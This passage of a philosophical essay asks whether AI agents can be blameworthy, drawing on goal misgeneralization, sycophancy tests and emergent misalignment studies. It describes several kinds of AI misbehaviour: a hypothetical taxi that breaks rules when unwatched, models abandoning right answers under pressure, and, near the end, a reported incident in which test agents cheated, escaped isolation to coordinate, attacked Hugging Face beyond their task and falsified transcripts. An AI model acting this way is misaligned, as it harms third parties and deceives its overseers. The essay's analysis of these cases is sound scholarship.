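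### Learning a stand-in for the goal

Penalties may improve an agent's conduct without teaching it what people meant to teach. In an early demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran skilfully to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

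The agents had learned something like "go right", which had earned exactly the same rewards as "get the coin" in every training level. The coin had some effect on their behavior, since they missed it a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing it at random in 2% of training levels improved the results greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

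In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training allows this. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top corner of 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training for the highest average reward does very little to correct it. In the odd maze, though, it gets 0 when it could have got 1. This shortfall from the best possible play is its regret, and training that minimises the worst expected regret has to correct what the mouse does in the odd maze. The paper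 proves that training for the highest average is vulnerable when situations like the odd maze are rare enough, and that minimising the worst expected regret is robust. This presumably helps only if the trainers can produce the odd mazes. How an agent's training history shapes what it will pursue elsewhere was still an open question in 2026, when *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied it with agents trained to seek objects of a particular colour and shape.

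Rebukes can be ambiguous in the same way. If the owner only ever shouts from the window, every rebuke fits both "keep off the flowers" and "keep off the flowers when someone is at the window". On Smart's theory it hardly matters which rule the robot has learned, as long as its conduct improves. On the later theories of Vargas and McGeer, the blame has worked only if the robot has learned the first rule, and good conduct while the owner is watching cannot show whether it has.

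An agent that runs past the coin doesn't seem to be to blame, however we classify it. A person who had played only those levels would have a perfect excuse, because nothing had shown her that the coin was the goal.

### Do these agents act for goals?

Saying that the agent wanted to go right assumes that it has goals. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test based on an agent's behavior. An agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new setting, but its movements are more probable if we assume it is pursuing some reward than if we assume it is a mere device.

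On Butlin's view, something is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs selectively, through a process that is sensitive to how each output affects what comes next. A spam filter doesn't qualify, because how it classifies one message doesn't affect which message arrives next. A program that learned to play Atari games does qualify. Its learning rule gives credit to moves that earn no points themselves but are necessary for reaching the part of the game where the points are, so the program makes those moves because of what they lead to.

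This view has some surprising results. In the first version of the delivery example, each delivery ended after a single choice. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Butlin says systems that solve such problems are not generally agents, so the robot that learned from an immediate shout is probably not one, while the robot that learned from the scolding at the door may be. Freezing an agent after training doesn't stop it being an agent. But suppose engineers train a second system to copy a frozen agent's choices in every situation, by giving it the right answers. The copy would behave identically, but Butlin says it would not be an agent, because nothing in its history was sensitive to the consequences of its acts. Langosco and colleagues' test would give the same result for both systems.

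*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard, on which the essential feature of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Planning agents can do that, but an agent with only a list of values doesn't seem able to.

Butlin's account makes it reasonable to say that many reinforcement-learning agents act for goals, and an agent with a goal can do well or badly by its own standard. But he uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of success, and a heart can fail by such a standard without representing it. Having a goal is therefore not evidence that an agent represents norms in the sense that matters for blame, let alone that its goal is worth having.

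### A ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that a machine with the wrong goals, or without the right ones, can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, which concerns character. If someone treads on your foot to hurt you, you can rightly think her cruel and disapprove. They count this judgement and disapproval as a kind of blame, though it involves no resentment and doesn't license punishment.

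They compare a human taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Travis cares only about profit. Late one night, he sees a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so he drives over the man. Tesber's main goal is also profit. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually serves this goal, but that breaking them is faster when nobody is watching. It detects the man, detects no witnesses, and drives over him.

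Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues extend the verdict to Tesber using a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that an agent is blameworthy if an intrinsic desire for something bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good, explains its act. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire makes reinforcement learning relevant to blame. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. When he gets a step right, she smiles, and the smile strengthens the link between seeing her foot move and moving his own. According to the theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system is built so that representing a smile makes a positive learning signal more likely. If Tesber's learning system responds to profit in the same way, Tesber wants profit. Altehenger and colleagues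 argue that Tesber probably also has desires on theories that define them by what they dispose an agent to do or by their function. Only a theory that defines desire by feelings leaves the question open.

The last step is to show that the missing desire explains the killing. An absence explains something only if the missing thing could easily have been present and would have made a difference. Crops fail because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to all creatures on Earth, since that was never likely to happen. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, or it could have learned one in a better environment, and then it would have stopped. So its lack of that desire explains what it did, and it is blameworthy.

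The taxi is a simpler case than CoinRun. In CoinRun, the reward came from the coin, so the theory seems to imply that the agent wanted the coin even as it ran past it. A defender of the theory could answer that the game supplied the reward, and that the agent may never have represented having the coin at all. Theories that define desire by dispositions to act imply that it wanted to move right. *Reward Function Design* explains that many planning agents judge plans by a learned estimate of value, not by the reward itself, and that the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. To condemn a real taxi for what it cared about, we would first have to find out whether its conduct expressed the reward or the learned estimate.

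### Dogs, designers and fixed rewards

Dogs and toddlers also have desires and lack many good ones, so the argument may make them blameworthy too. Altehenger and colleagues reply that dogs are biologically incapable of having a desire not to kill people, so the absence of that desire explains nothing. They add that disapproving of a dog in this sense would not be so terrible.

The first reply makes blame depend on the wrong thing. Suppose Tesber's makers had burned its goals into a chip that nobody could alter, and had never seriously considered any others. The possibility of a kinder Tesber would then be remote, like the dog's, and Tesber would escape blame for the same killing. The faulty wiring in Marcia's building raised a similar problem for Coates and Swenson. In both cases, how easily someone else might have changed the situation seems irrelevant to what the agent's conduct shows about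 the agent.

A better reason to treat Tesber differently from the dog is that Tesber recognises a man in the road and gives his life no weight. Travis is indifferent in the same way, since he knows what he is driving over. A taxi that detected only an obstacle of a certain height could hardly count as ruthless, even if it were easy to reprogram. The delivery robot is like that taxi. It represents positions and rewards but not anyone's garden, so "inconsiderate" is the wrong word for it.

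Another objection, from the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä, is that robots are like victims of manipulation, because somebody else engineered their characters. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a bad upbringing, or even an evil neuroscientist, may explain how Travis became ruthless, and may make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. That seems right for the kind of blame they defend. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that algorithms cannot feel, and therefore have no desires and no will to be good or bad. Altehenger and colleagues reject this but don't argue against it at length.

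The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada makes the most developed objection in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Sripada starts from the fact that somebody, or evolution, must fix an agent's reward function before it can learn anything. If the function rewards cheese over grapes, the agent may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. Learning won't change the function either, because the function determines what counts as learning. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does, because it can neither knowingly do good nor learn to want to.

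He considers several ways around the problem that somebody else fixes the agent's reward function. A larger world gives the agent more to do in pursuit of the same ends, and randomness only makes it less predictable. If a higher-level reward function chooses among lower ones, somebody has still fixed the higher one. An agent rewarded for doing "whatever morality requires" could reason its way to better principles, but another might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and good principles would not move it. The agent also differs from someone whose false beliefs give way to enough evidence, because its reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, not to the beliefs.

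The argument is strongest against the idea that machines deserve to suffer for what they do. It leaves Altehenger and colleagues' claim mostly intact, since we may rightly deplore an agent's wants even if it could not have wanted anything else. Sripada accepts that if human beings are reinforcement-learning agents, we are not truly responsible either, and he treats whether we are such agents as an open empirical question. So anyone who uses his argument to exempt robots while blaming their makers has to show that the makers are not reinforcement-learning agents.

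His distinction between the values an agent learns and the reward function it learns from also suggests a rule for Fischer and Ravizza, who need to say when feedback replaces the mechanism that produced an act. Under this rule, a rebuke that changes the robot's values is part of how the mechanism works, but rewriting the reward function replaces the mechanism, as recalibrating a thermostat does.

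### What each view implies

Even with that rule, the delivery robot fails Fischer and Ravizza's test. It reacts to penalties, but it does not recognise moral reasons or see itself as a fair target of blame. Wallace would also exempt it because it cannot grasp moral reasons. Jefferson would exempt it because the shouting only conditions it, as saying "no" conditions a one-year-old. The ability to plan does not change any of these conclusions.

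The robot with the stored rule comes closer to meeting List's conditions, because it judges its own plans by a standard and responds correctly. But List requires judgements about what one ought to do, and checking a position against a map of flowerbeds is a very limited form of such judgement. On Gogoshin's standard, the first robot fails because it goes back to the flowers, and the planner fails because it crosses when the drive is empty. The robot with the stored rule reliably follows one norm, which is probably too few. CoinRun adds a practical difficulty for her standard, since an agent can look reliable in every situation tested and turn out to have learned something else.

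If blame rises with flexibility alone, all these robots deserve more blame than a spam filter, though perhaps not much more, since the Atari program lost its ability to play one game when its makers trained it on the next. The planner would deserve the most blame for a trampled flowerbed and the rule-follower the least, even though only the rule-follower represents a norm. If blame requires every capacity, none of the robots deserves any, because they all score zero for reason sensitivity.

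Tesber also has no sensitivity to moral reasons, since a man's life makes no difference to what it does. Views that require such sensitivity therefore exempt it from blame, while Altehenger and colleagues condemn it for the same indifference. If its engineers gave it a weak desire not to kill, which an ordinary fare still outweighed, it would have a little reason sensitivity. On the graded view that makes every capacity necessary, it could then merit a little blame for running the man over. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, it would presumably merit slightly less blame than before, because it would care slightly more. The first answer is more plausible if blame is a rebuke, which must appeal to some concern the taxi has. The second is more plausible if blame is disapproval, which Tesber merits most when it cares nothing about the man.

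## What do tests show about how language models respond to norms and reasons?

The delivery robot received the owner's shout only as the number −1. A language model receives a complaint as text, so it could respond to the complaint's content as well as to the fact that someone complained. Researchers have tested whether it does, mostly by arguing with models and counting how often they change their answers. Interpreting those counts requires knowing how a correction gets into a model.

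### Rebukes, ratings and written norms

A language model writes each reply by combining its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, with the text of the conversation so far. If a user asks for a train to Leeds and then complains that the one the model picked doesn't run on Sundays, the complaint becomes part of that text and affects the next reply, but the parameters stay the same. The complaint has no effect on a new conversation unless a program has saved a note about it and adds the note to the new text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses "in-context updating" for the way a model revises its answers when new information enters a conversation.

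Developers can also use people's reactions in later training, which does change the parameters. A common method is to ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model to predict their choices, and adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the second model. One complaint about a train will make little difference, but thousands of similar reactions can change how the model treats everyone.

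Rewards can also teach a model the wrong thing, as happened in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that traced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, to such rewards. Human raters, and the models that predict their choices, favour agreeable answers over correct ones. Filtering the training data may not prevent this, since *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites two works from 2026 in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines how sycophancy emerges by running the same tests on copies of models from three families, saved at different points in their training.

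Some developers also write a document describing how they want a model to behave and train the model to follow it. Anthropic released a new edition of its document for the Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in January. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the older guidelines to new situations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the new text directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. Azar also describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, although some absolute bans remain, such as one on helping with bioweapons. Several Claude models contributed to the document.

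OpenAI's equivalent relies more on a hierarchy of authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. The models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution. These documents are therefore good evidence of what the developers want, but only tests can show what the models learned.

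### How far does narrow training spread?

The spam filter that learned to let invoices through became no better at letting receipts through, except where the two shared words. Training can change a language model far more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

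Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, evaluating more than a million responses. Only two of the 12 showed the effect consistently across repeated training runs. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could prevent it. With medical training data, stopping early kept models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases.

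Emergent misalignment is therefore real but far from universal, and it varies even within a single model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's alignment after narrow fine-tuning varied across test questions. They could predict much of this variation from the model's internal activity on those questions before the fine-tuning. What a model learns from a few thousand bad examples seems to depend partly on what it was like beforehand.

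How a model misbehaves after fine-tuning also depends on the training examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful training set with a similar but harmless one. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave harmful recommendations. The harmless comparison matters because fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything, and a careless measure may count its confused answers as malicious. Earlier scores also changed substantially when researchers graded the same outputs with a different judge or cut-off.

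These experiments show that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior across many subjects, a kind of flexibility the spam filter lacked. But they all taught models to behave badly, and researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, so a developer who trains a model out of one fault can't assume that the improvement will spread as far.

### Does a model hold a rule apart from its wording?

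Researchers can look for a rule inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect something from the model's internal activity, such as whether the model treats a sentence as true. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) reviews the results in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* and is pessimistic. He reports that probes for belief fail to generalise even to negated sentences, and that probes for truthfulness may work on one task and fail on another.

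Negation matters for rules because "you must tell her" and "you must not tell her" require opposite things. A probe that can't distinguish them can't establish that a model holds either rule. But the problem may be with the probe, so its failure isn't evidence that models have no rules.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that finding beliefs and desires inside models will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and proposes looking at behaviour instead. On the view he adopts, someone committed to a norm accepts criticism for breaking it and tries to do better. He treats it as a sign of such a commitment when a system keeps meeting the norm as well as it can after its own limits change. For example, a student whose exam is cut from an hour to ten minutes will work differently, but if she cares about getting the answers right, she will still look for the best way to do it. His argument is philosophical,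 and experiments would be needed to show how well any particular model does.

Pulipaka and colleagues provide some behavioural evidence, although they designed their test, FIGS, to measure sycophancy. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 scenarios in six areas of everyday life. In each scenario, a second language model plays a user who pressures the assistant over five messages, and a third grades the conversation. For example, a team lead might want the assistant to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, though there is no evidence that he did.

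With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), the models were sycophantic in between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 scenarios that tested for it. A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced the rate from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of them, and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. A short list of general rules changed what the models did across many subjects, which is hard to explain if they only match the wording of an instruction to similar wording in a question.

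The same prompt also made all eight models colder. They more often failed to acknowledge what users had told them about their feelings or circumstances, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on scenarios testing this rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The prompt asked for a neutral tone, which explains some of this. But two of four assistants still became colder when the researchers gave them an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth.

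Someone who understood the rule "don't change your view without evidence" would see that she could follow it and still be sympathetic. These models seem to have picked up a colder manner along with the rule. Another prompt, which asked for both firmness and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. But the researchers had tuned the prompt against their own grading scheme, so it may work less well elsewhere.

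Small models may not follow such a rule at all. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, not to change its answer without a reason. When a user then expressed doubt, the model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without the instruction. Lee allowed only very short replies, so the test is not a fair comparison with FIGS, but it shows that putting a norm in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

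### Pressing sound and unsound objections

If a system is sensitive to reasons, a sound complaint should affect it differently from a baseless one. In *SycEval*, the best-known test of whether models change their answers when challenged, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. All three models have since been superseded. The researchers used four increasingly strong objections: a bare contradiction, a claim to be an expert, an invented justification and a made-up citation. In 43.5% of 15,345 replies the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.7% from right to wrong.

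These figures understate how likely a model was to abandon a right answer, because Fanous and colleagues calculated both as shares of all replies, including those that followed a wrong first answer. At least 43.5% of replies followed a wrong first answer, so at most 56.5% followed a right one. The models therefore abandoned more than a quarter of their right answers. If only 30% of replies followed a right answer, they abandoned about half.

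The objections also fail to separate good reasons from bad ones. In the procedure described in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, when the model's first answer is wrong, the challenger argues for the correct one, but with fabricated support, just as it does when arguing for a wrong answer. A model that switches to the right answer may have recognised that it was correct, or may simply have given in. Fanous and colleagues call changes to right answers progressive sycophancy and changes to wrong answers regressive sycophancy.

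Gupta and colleagues found another problem in SycEval's wording. Its two weakest kinds of objection named an alternative answer when they came before the model's answer, but not when they came after it. Gupta and colleagues added later objections that named an answer and tested them on three small open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Naming an answer made the models follow the user between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points more often. SycEval had reported that models yielded more when the objection came first, but once both versions named an answer, three of the five comparisons showed the opposite.

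A newer model does better on SycEval, though how much better depends on the grader. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, using the strongest objections. GPT-4o found 47 changes from right to wrong answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash found 19 when grading the same replies. The researchers then checked 20 cases that Gemini had flagged and their own judge had cleared. In 11 of them, Luna had kept its correct answer, and the phrasing or format of the reply had misled the grader. In the other nine, Luna had properly corrected a mistake. In the original study, humans checked only 20 decisions in each subject.

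Lee measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones when a user questioned them without giving a reason. After each answer to a multiple-choice question, the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee also varied how long the replies could be. With a limit of 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The longer replies gave it room to work through the question again.

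| Study and model | Objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanous and colleagues: three 2024-era commercial models | Four strengths, pooled | 14.7% of all replies | 43.5% of all replies |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna, graded by GPT-4o | Invented citation | 47 of 400 questions | 46 of 400 questions |
| The same answers, graded by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Invented citation | 19 of 400 questions | 21 of 400 questions |
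| Lee: Qwen3-4B, replies up to 1,024 tokens | Bare doubt | 13.6% of right answers | 43.2% of wrong answers |
| Qwen3-8B, same length | Bare doubt | 12.6% of right answers | 43.1% of wrong answers |
| OLMo-2 7B, same length | Bare doubt | 19.7% of right answers | 33.7% of wrong answers |

Whether a bare challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then

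change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*.

Qwen3-4B first answered about 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. When a user then said only that he was unsure, it corrected about 147 of its 340 mistakes and abandoned about 90 of its right answers, a net gain of 57. At the same rates, a model that started with 950 right answers would have a net loss of about 108, because it would have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to abandon. A stronger model would probably have different rates, but it would still have more right answers to lose by giving way.

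Lee's results can't show that the model weighs complaints, because the user's words were the same whether it had been right or wrong. They do show that, given enough room, it often checks its work after a complaint, unlike a neighbour who turns his music down whenever anyone bangs on the wall. However, the model also abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%, so uncertainty doesn't explain every case in which it gave in.

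### Does a better reason have more effect?

Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They added a statement backing a wrong answer, and varied the support for that answer while keeping the answer the same. The models adopted it more often when it seemed to come from an expert or a reference work than when the user merely believed it. They also followed a source more often if the prompt said it had usually been correct. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

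The models do respond to the apparent strength of evidence, but one sentence in a prompt is enough to make evidence look strong. Most models gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of a lookup tool's output as to the output itself. People who can't check a claim often do the same. In this respect the models resemble the spam filter that gave more weight to reports from users with good records, except that the models adjust to a new source as soon as they read about it.

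In a further test, half the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time (Anthropic has since released newer versions of both). When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. The better source raised each model's rate by roughly a quarter, so the main difference between them is how ready they are to change their answers at all, even though Opus 5's lower rate with users makes it look much less sycophantic. Opus 5 may have had better grounds for confidence in some of its first answers, although half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong.

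Other evidence suggests that developers may make a model more stubborn when they try to make it less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues set a tiny group of parameters in open models to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left general performance largely intact, but made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from several methods, some applied during training and others while a model is running. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), more accurate models were more resistant to users' opinions, whether those opinions were right or wrong.

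Lee's results suggest that part of this trade-off comes from cutting models off before they have finished reasoning. With short replies, a probe trained only on cases where the first answer was wrong also helped predict when a model would abandon a right one, as if a single tendency to change answers caused both. With full replies, the probe no longer helped predict when models would abandon right answers. Both findings may hold under their own conditions, since Shapira and colleagues tested larger models and gave them claims to weigh, while Lee only expressed doubt without offering any claims.

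FIGS tests separately whether models resist pressure and whether they accept evidence. In the case of the missed deadline, the assistant has no reason to change its assessment if the team lead just insists that it take her side, but it has a very good reason if she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits holding back his work on purpose. With the ordinary prompt, models gave way to mere pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average. In the 16 runs, with either prompt, the judge found no model that wrongly refused to revise its position.

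The second result probably reflects the scenarios as much as the models, because a signed confession is easy evidence to accept. The figure for giving way also needs some caution, because Pulipaka and colleagues built each scenario twice and usually kept the version that had defeated another model, so their cases were harder than typical ones. Their judge's agreement with human graders on new conversations was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is reasonable but leaves room for errors. They also tested only conversation, whereas a model that works as an agent with tools can face pressure while it is deciding what to do.

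*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests whether models tutoring statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, stand by correct work when a simulated student doubts it. Some models rejected the work even though they had solved the same problem themselves, and the ranking of models on resisting the student's doubt differed substantially from their ranking on solving problems. The scores of weaker models also reflect inability, since a model that can't solve a problem may not recognize that the student has solved it.

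### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a sensible conclusion by weighing evidence unfairly. Suppose the team lead's records show that her colleague was overloaded. An assistant might agree that malice is unproven, but treat the missed deadline as serious evidence and dismiss the records. The FIGS judge marks this as a separate fault, and found it in 18% of sycophancy scenarios with the ordinary prompt. It also found praise or blame out of proportion to what anyone knew in 16% of scenarios, some of which may be the same ones. These are moral judgements about people, so the test bears on moral reasoning as well as accuracy, although a language model did the grading.

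In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad closely examined one exchange with a Claude Sonnet model from November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban because adults should be free to choose and the products comfort lonely people, and it recommended regulation. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using harsher terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, noting that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them.

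Muhammad counts this against the model, because exploitation can be a reason for prohibition and the model never explained why regulation was still enough. That is a fair criticism of the argument, but it would also have been a bad sign if the new wording alone had reversed the conclusion. "Manipulative targeting" adds a claim about how companies behave, which the model should weigh, while much of the rest describes in more hostile terms risks the model had already mentioned.

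Other research suggests that moral verdicts shift with framing. Zhou and Manning Littlejohn conclude that moral sycophancy is conditional and asymmetric, and that it varies with the context and the moral domain. Gupta and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though on factual questions rather than moral ones. They moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question, and gave the models identical made-up arguments. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, this change made Qwen2.5-3B abandon its right answers 19 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

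The position of a formatting instruction is no reason to believe or doubt anything. The instruction's wording also changed slightly and the models were small, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that one template had opposite effects on two models. Researchers who use a single template may mistake an effect of its layout for a difference in how well models respond to reasons.

### Do models say what changed their answers?

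When a person apologises for a mistake, she usually thinks she made one, but an apology from some models is poor evidence of this. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to Lee's challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. The larger Qwen models never conceded a point while keeping a right answer. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes concedes briefly and then rebuts the user point by point, as it did in seven of the 11 cases where a grader wrongly marked its answer as changed.

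*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that having a model write out its reasoning before it answers generally reduces sycophancy, and protects right answers better than wrong ones, but that the reasoning can also hide the sycophancy that remains. A reader may see a plausible argument for the answer the user wanted and be unable to tell that the user's opinion prompted it.

In a test by Shapira and colleagues, language models influenced by a user's false claim did not seem to be hiding disagreement to please the user. The researchers told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that only factual correctness counted. The false claim had about the same effect either way, and the researchers checked separately that the models understood who would be reading. The models' explanations may still be inaccurate,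 since the claim may have influenced them in ways they don't mention.

Muhammad's exchange shows a different gap between describing a change of mind and making one. He told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict its earlier claim about comfort and would make prohibition "more defensible", but it never said that the earlier claim was false, and it kept treating the studies as hypothetical. This caution was reasonable, since Muhammad had invented the studies for the question. People also often concede that a fact would matter without withdrawing what they said before.

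To check a model's explanation of its answer properly, researchers need to know what caused the answer. Fleig-Goldstein discusses a proposal to read a model's beliefs from the probability that it will assent to a sentence. Its proponents accept that this works only if the model has no aim besides telling the truth, since otherwise the probability shows what the model is likely to say rather than what it believes. Changing one feature of a conversation at a time avoids that problem. When Gupta and colleagues moved the formatting instruction, the arguments stayed the same, so a model that explained its change of answer by those arguments alone would have left out part of the cause.

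## How does each view classify frontier language models?

Most of the tests measured how models answer questions, but people usually blame someone for an act. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, on cybersecurity problems. Some of the problems were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

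OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope for their tasks. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, at least 20 agents considered whether to join the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but the investigators found no evidence that any agent did.

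So some agents registered a reason against the attack, but it could have been either of two kinds of reason. "Out of scope" describes the limits of a task, and an agent might treat those limits as a sign of when it could get caught, as the planning robot treated the owner's car in the drive. Many of the agents did expect the scorer to disqualify them if it found that they had cheated. "Malicious", by contrast, is a judgement about the act itself.

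The records also need some caution, because there were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that agents had falsified, though always on a small scale. The evidence for what a particular agent wrote is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many agents reasoned in the same way.

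### Reliable conduct and moral judgement

Gogoshin's minimum is the lowest of the four, since it requires only that an agent reliably follow the norms of its social environment, whatever its reasons. An assistant that helps people with recipes, letters and tax forms probably comes close to meeting it. Its worst habit is telling people what they want to hear, which many responsible adults also do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fall short of it if the relevant norms are those of the people they affected.

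But they had their own social environment and followed many of its norms. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another's work. One agent wanted to replace a shared file that another agent was responsible for. It worried about breaking the rule that only one agent should change the file, so it looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and went ahead only when nobody objected. A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Judged by their conduct within the group, many of the agents were reliable members. Gogoshin therefore has to say whose norms count, and the obvious answer includes the norms of anyone the agents can harm. The attackers then fail her test and escape blame for the attack, like the adults she exempts because they persistently break moral norms.

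List requires moral judgement, knowledge and control. The agent that refused to join judged its options by a norm and acted on the judgement, and it evidently had the information and control to do so. The hundreds of agents that recognised a limit and ignored it raise a doubt, because List also requires a system to respond correctly to its own judgements. He must mean a general ability to do so, because otherwise nothing that met his conditions could ever do wrong. A company whose ethics committee approves a fraud, for example, is still responsible for it. The agent that refused is some evidence that current models have the general ability to respond correctly. Frontier models are more likely to meet List's minimum already than any of the other three.

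### Recognising reasons and governing oneself by them

Fischer and Ravizza's condition on reacting to reasons is easy to meet, since an agent only has to react to one sufficient reason in one possible situation. Models that changed their assessment after seeing the colleague's confession meet it.

Recognising reasons in an understandable pattern is harder. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, timfduffy argues that models easily satisfy the requirement to consider reasons, because stronger arguments are more likely to convince them. That is partly right, since models give more weight to an expert than to a user's hunch. But moving a formatting instruction also changed how often two small models gave in, which is the sort of influence McKenna's Yankees cap example was meant to rule out. The largest models may have fewer such quirks, but nobody has shown that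 they have none.

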